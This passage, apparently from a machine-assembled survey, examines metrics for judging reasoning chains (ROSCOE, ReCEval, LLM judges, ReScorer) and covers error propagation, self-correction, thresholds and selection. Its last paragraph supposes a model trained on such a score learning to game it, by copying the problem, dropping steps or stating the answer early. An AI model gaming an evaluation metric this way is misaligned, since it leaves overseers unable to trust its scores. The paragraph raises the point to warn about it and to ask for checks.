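Accepting every step would score about 0.33, so by 50 steps the judge has lost most of its ability to find errors. In one example, a chain derives SG using a rule that doesn't exist, then correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. The judge caught the false rule but accepted the next step. ROSCOE's Source-Consistency and ReCEval's contradiction score rejected both steps, but they also rejected a correct earlier step.

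The team designed ClaimTrees around carried-forward errors, so ARES does best there. On DeltaBench, with GPT-4o-mini, ARES was only 0.01 ahead of the simpler method that uses all earlier steps. On puzzles where the inserted errors had no consequences, the judge scored between 0.97 and 1.00 and Self-Consistency between 0.94 and 0.96. According to the paper, all methods did equally well in this test, but ReCEval's score within a step never rose above 0.36.

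It is debatable whether a step that correctly builds on a mistake is itself an error, and the datasets handle such steps differently. For arithmetic, Golovneva and colleagues told annotators to ignore mistakes from earlier steps. REVEAL leaves an inference undefined if it follows a bad one. Kohli and colleagues told their judges on Hard2Verify to reject any step based on an error. If an earlier step wrongly produced an 8, the step "8 + 8 = 16" would be correct under the first rule, unlabelled under the second and incorrect under the third. The choice of rule alone could change a metric's ranking, so studies should state which one their annotators followed.

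### Several premises for one step

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) represents a reasoning chain as a graph, with arrows from each step to the steps that depend on it. Lines of reasoning can continue, branch or merge. Merging causes the most trouble for ROSCOE and for ReCEval's score between steps, because both compare sentences in pairs. You et al. give this as a reason for both suites' failures.

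Testing combinations of premises solves this for short chains, but longer chains soon require too much computation. The audit by Kohli and colleagues allows one or two premises per set. A problem followed by eight steps has 120 combinations of a premise set and a later step. With a hundred steps, there are 171,700, and allowing three premises adds about four million more. A long chain would need strict limits on which sets to try, and those limits could exclude a premise that a step needs, such as a definition from 80 steps earlier.

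The alternative, supplying all the earlier steps at once, takes one question per step, but the model must find the relevant premises in a growing text that may contain mistakes. ARES drops doubtful statements from that text but requires more questions. In practice it needed far fewer passes than the bound requires. With 17 passes per step instead of 265 for a ten-step chain, its macro-F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.60 on PRMBench and from 0.71 to 0.69 on DeltaBench.

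### Self-correction

Recent reasoning models often correct their own mistakes within a chain. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics were not designed for such chains. Suppose a chain contains "7 + 8 = 16" followed by "Wait, 7 + 8 = 15", and the entailment model gives these two steps a contradiction probability of 0.95. ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score is then 0.05. A chain that first gets 15 and then wrongly changes it to 16 would have the same score. Deleting the correction from the first chain would remove the contradiction and raise the score, even though the chain would then end with the wrong answer.

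A judge that reads the whole chain can identify which result the model finally used. To match the human labels, it must flag the abandoned "7 + 8 = 16" if annotators mark every error, but not if they mark only errors that survive. A metric that rates each step in isolation can't follow the second rule, because nothing in the step shows that the model will later withdraw it. A test set for current models therefore needs a separate label for errors that the chain corrects.

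### The worst step among hundreds

In both suites, a chain's contradiction scores depend on its worst step or pair, so long chains require an extremely low false-alarm rate. On Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 97.2% of the good steps. If its mistakes were independent, a sound chain of nine steps, about the average there, would pass 77% of the time. That rate would fall to 6% for a sound chain of 100 steps and almost to zero for one of 300.

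For 90% of sound 300-step chains to pass, a method could raise a false alarm on only about one in 2,800 steps. Self-Consistency compares every pair of steps, or 44,850 pairs in a 300-step chain, so it could raise a false alarm on only about one in 426,000 pairs. These requirements are somewhat too strict because false alarms cluster in practice, but no method in these studies comes close to meeting them.

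There is little good evidence on whether an average would work better than the minimum. Xia and colleagues report that the minimum beat the average by a large margin for finding wrong steps. But the seven AUCs they list for the minimum are identical to their results for locating individual steps, and the seven for the average are identical to those of a different scoring formula. The comparison probably contains a copying error.

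Their results for redundancy don't have this problem. Averaging the step scores beat using only the most redundant step's score for all seven models, by 0.5 to 2.7 points of AUC. They suggest averaging helps because it reduces the noise in individual scores. If so, it should help more in longer chains, where the most extreme score is more likely to be a mistake.

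## Turning scores into decisions: thresholds, ranking and fitting to human ratings

Somers' D depends only on whether faulty chains rank below sound ones. Discarding chains or sending them to a reviewer also requires a threshold, a score below which a chain is flagged. A threshold that works on one dataset can be useless on another, even if the metric ranks the chains perfectly in both.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

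Golovneva and colleagues show this with Info-Chain, which measures the similarity between the whole chain and the whole problem. On Entailment Bank, a threshold near 0.95 separates most chains with a repeated step from clean ones. On EQASC, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, the same threshold would flag almost every chain, including the clean ones. Scores from the older text metrics also shift between datasets.

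The difference probably comes from the problems. An Entailment Bank problem lists the facts that the chain quotes, so a clean chain closely resembles the problem. An EQASC problem can be a single short question, such as "Where is water likely to form beads?", so the explanation has to add facts the question doesn't mention.

Suppose clean chains score 0.98 and faulty ones 0.90 in one dataset, and 0.85 and 0.75 in another. D is 1 in both, but a threshold of 0.95 classifies every chain correctly in the first dataset and flags every chain as faulty in the second.

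Some thresholds transfer between datasets partly because the formula gives an error the same score on each one. For example, a word-for-word repetition always brings ROSCOE's repetition scores to about 0, so a threshold just above 0 catches exact repetitions on any dataset. The number of false alarms varies, however. EQASC had none because its steps are unusually dissimilar, but every other dataset with multi-step chains had some clean chains that scored below the threshold.

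ReCEval's information gain also has a natural threshold at zero. Prasad and colleagues interpret a positive gain as a sign that a step is informative, and a zero or negative gain as a sign that it isn't. They report that in the EB-challenge development set, every step has a positive gain in 73% of the correct chains and in 35% to 39% of those with a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant step. Flagging chains with any zero or negative gain would therefore catch 61% to 65% of the faulty chains, but would also flag 27% of the correct ones. Requiring only a positive total gain over each pair of consecutive steps would reduce false alarms to 12%, but would catch only 27% to 31% of the faulty chains. Prasad and colleagues also warn that gains can differ greatly between problems, even within a dataset.

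Recalibration can help only if it does more than rescale one score. Any increasing function fitted on Entailment Bank would leave the chains in the same order, so the rescaled threshold would flag the same EQASC chains as before. A successful correction needs either other information about the chain or labels from the new dataset. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) took the first approach for a system that retrieves documents and answers once a score is high enough. The median raw score varied by 0.352 across six datasets. A logistic model fitted on one dataset, using several diagnostic measurements, reduced this variation to 0.048. Similar medians make a threshold more consistent, but they don't prove that it is equally accurate on every dataset.

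### What a D of 0.25 is worth

Even on the dataset where someone chose the threshold, a modest correlation gives a weak detector. Annotators found logic errors in 57 of the 200 GSM8K chains, or 28.5%, and ReCEval's best D for these errors is 0.25. To turn this into a detection rate, one has to assume something about the distribution of the scores. The simplest assumption is that the scores of chains with and without logic errors follow two bell curves of equal width. The calculation then has four steps:

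1. A D of 0.25 is an AUC of 0.625.
2. Two such curves have this AUC if their means are √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.625) = 0.45 standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. If the user accepts false alarms on 20% of the chains without logic errors, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations below their mean. That is 0.39 below the mean of the faulty chains.
4. The share of faulty chains below the threshold is Φ(−0.39), or about 35%.

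The metric would flag about 20 of the 57 faulty chains and 29 of the other 143, so about 41% of the flagged chains would have a logic error. If the user discarded all the flagged chains, the error rate would fall only from 28.5% to 24.5%. The next table repeats the calculation for higher values of D, with the same 20% false-alarm rate.

| D | Faulty chains caught | Flagged chains that are faulty | Faulty share of the rest |
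|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 41% | 24.5% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 52% | 18.5% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 61% | 9.7% |

The weak metric still performs poorly at a stricter threshold. If it flagged only 5% of the chains without logic errors, it would catch 12% of the chains with logic errors, and about half of its flags would still be wrong. Some of the wrongly flagged chains may contain other kinds of error, so not all of them would waste a reviewer's time.

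The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around this D of 0.25 is wide, running from about 0.07 to 0.43. That range corresponds to catching between 24% and 48% of the faulty chains at the original threshold. The D is also the highest among ReCEval's variants, so it is probably a slight overestimate.

The bell curves may be a poor approximation. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) shows how far off they can be in a different task, where text classifiers must reject an input if no offered label fits. On the TREC question set, two models had AUCs of 0.865 and 0.846. At the chosen thresholds, the first detected 33.9% of the inputs it should have rejected, with 3.7% false rejections, and the second detected 45.0%, with 1.8% false rejections. Given those AUCs and false rejection rates, equal bell curves would predict detection rates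 of 41% and 26%, which is the wrong order. The detection rates in the table above are therefore rough guides, and a user needs to measure the real ones on labelled chains.

### Choosing among sampled chains

Picking the best of several chains for the same problem needs no threshold and avoids score drift between problems. Prasad and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters. They sampled 20 chains per problem at a temperature of 0.7 and chose the one that scored highest on every metric used. If no chain did, they ranked the chains on each metric and chose the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

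| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (one chain, always the most probable next token) | 17.3% |
| ROSCOE, alignment and similarity | 17.8% |
| ROSCOE, repetition | 18.6% |
| ROSCOE, logical inference | 19.0% |
| ReCEval, informativeness | 18.7% |
| ReCEval, correctness | 19.6% |
| ReCEval, both | 20.5% |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so ReCEval's lead is about 20 problems over the best ROSCOE group and about 42 over greedy decoding. If the results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, or 20 problems. The first lead could easily be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. The true standard errors may be smaller because all the methods answered the same problems, but they can't be calculated from the published totals alone.

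Two simple baselines are missing. Choosing one of the 20 chains at random would show how much of the change comes from sampling instead of scoring. Taking the most common final answer could raise accuracy without assessing the steps. It would also help to report how often at least one of the 20 chains reached the correct answer, because that is the highest accuracy possible when selecting among them.

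Better answers are weak evidence of better error detection. The test gives full credit for a chain that reaches the right answer through a false step, but no credit for choosing the soundest of 20 chains if they all end in a wrong answer. A score could also do well by favouring answers that a language model rates as plausible. With ReCEval's full method, 79.5% of the selected chains still had wrong answers, so ranking first among 20 is little evidence that a chain is sound.

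Researchers have found the same problem with process reward models, evaluators trained to score individual steps. Zheng and colleagues object that the results of such selection tests depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds that the tests inflate results for evaluators that tolerate flawed steps before a right answer, and that optimising only for selection pushes evaluators towards judging the final answer. It recommends also testing whether evaluators can detect errors in individual steps.

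Newer work reports error detection and selection separately. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for instance, measures detection on ProcessBench and selection on 500 MATH problems. For three evaluators with continuous scores, it uses the detection threshold that gives the highest F1 on ProcessBench's own MATH problems. Their detection results on those problems are therefore slightly inflated, and the other parts of ProcessBench are a fairer test of whether the threshold transfers.

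### Fitting ROSCOE to human ratings

A user with several ROSCOE scores also has to combine them. Amazon's *ReScorer* (Mohta, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) does this with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each of 14 ROSCOE scores from labelled examples and outputs one number between 0 and 1. The weights can adapt to the task. In product classification, for example, a good explanation may need to repeat a word, as in "This product does not mention a glue gun, only glue bars". A general repetition score penalises this, but the regression can learn to give that score little weight or even reverse its effect.

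Mohta and colleagues used 764 classification tasks at Amazon. For each product, the language model Claude-v1 received the task description, the product details and a label assigned by people, and wrote a reason for the label. Annotators rated 2,906 reasons as high quality, 4 as medium and 52 as low, mostly because they contained hallucinations. The team counted medium and high ratings as good.

Because there were so few bad reasons, the team created more by pairing products with the wrong reasons. In 2,962 "easy" cases, the reason came from a random example, usually from another task. In 2,962 "hard" cases, it came from another product in the same task. Fewer than 1% of the bad examples therefore come from human judgements. The team trained the regression on 80% of the data and tested all methods on the rest. The table shows Somers' D for the human-labelled reasons alone and with the mismatched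 ones added.

| Method | Human labels only | + easy | + hard | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v2 as judge | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Average of the ROSCOE scores | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Best single ROSCOE score | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ReScorer | −0.11 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | −0.31 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

According to the paper, ReScorer aligns with human judgement 7% better than the language-model judge and 59% better than ROSCOE. These figures are differences between D values in the last column, 0.62 − 0.55 and 0.62 − 0.03, multiplied by 100. By AUC, ReScorer orders 81% of the pairs correctly, the judge 77% and the best single ROSCOE score 52%.

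"Human judgement" is a misleading name for that column, because two thirds of the test examples are artificial mismatches. On the human labels alone, ReScorer has a negative D. That isn't strong evidence against it, since the test set contains only about ten reasons that people rated as bad. With so few, an uninformative score would often have a D anywhere between −0.36 and 0.36, and all five methods are in that range.

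ReScorer's advantage on the mismatches also comes partly from training on examples of the hard kind, while the other methods had no training on this data. When the team trained it only on human-labelled reasons, its D was 0.22 on the human labels and 0.19 on the full test set. Still, the study shows that fitted weights can make ROSCOE much better at detecting a particular, known kind of fault.

In this study, Amazon tested its own method in one domain, and the test doesn't quite match the intended use. Amazon wants to use bad reasons to find wrong classifications, but in this dataset people supplied the labels and Claude-v1 wrote reasons for them. Persuasive reasons for wrong labels, which are the dangerous case, should therefore be rare here.

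The savings are easier to verify. The judge cost about $2,000 per million reasons because the team queried it several times for each one, while the ROSCOE scores cost $225, or 89% less. This comparison leaves out the cost of the human ratings needed to train ReScorer.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The four main uses for these scores need different evidence, because a wrong score does more harm in some than in others.

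A D computed on a dataset's human labels is the right kind of evidence for ranking chains within that dataset. It supports statements about groups, such as that the lower half of the ranking contains more logic errors than the upper half, but not comparisons between datasets. Comparing two models on the same problems is also risky if one writes longer chains or copies more from the question, since either difference can change the scores without changing the quality of the reasoning.

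Even a weak metric can help decide which chains people should review. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 20 lowest-scoring GSM8K chains would include about nine with logic errors, compared with about six among 20 chosen at random. Choosing a fixed share of chains, such as the lowest-scoring 10%, also avoids having to set an absolute threshold, although the number of errors in that share will vary between datasets. Reviewers should also read some unflagged chains, or they won't know which errors the metric misses.

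Rare errors make this less efficient. Only 1.8% of the reasons in Amazon's human-labelled data were bad. The study doesn't show that ReScorer's D of 0.62 holds for such natural errors. If it did, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of good reasons would flag about 550 of 10,000 reasons, and about 60 of these would be bad. Bad reasons would be six times as common among those flagged as in a random sample, but the threshold would miss two thirds of them.

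Automatic rejection needs stronger evidence because nobody catches the false alarms. The user needs to fix the threshold first, then measure its false-alarm rate on chains from the same source. Small samples aren't enough. In the text-classification study, researchers set thresholds to keep false rejections at or below 5% on a few dozen examples, but one model's rate on the Emotion dataset was 5.8% in the final test. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold rejects fewer than 1% of sound chains takes about 300 sound chains with no rejections. None of the published ROSCOE or ReCEval results on human-labelled chains meets this standard.

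Using a score as a training reward is the most demanding case, because training changes the chains. The model learns to produce whatever scores highest, including chains unlike any in the validation set. With ROSCOE, it could copy the problem to raise Faithfulness-Step, or leave out steps to avoid contradictions. With ReCEval, it could state its answer early to get a large information gain. A high D on existing chains can't rule this out. Neither can Prasad and colleagues' selection test, because the model that wrote the 20 chains had never been trained to maximize the metric. Checking for this would require a training run in which people label new chains at intervals to see whether the reasoning improves along with the score.
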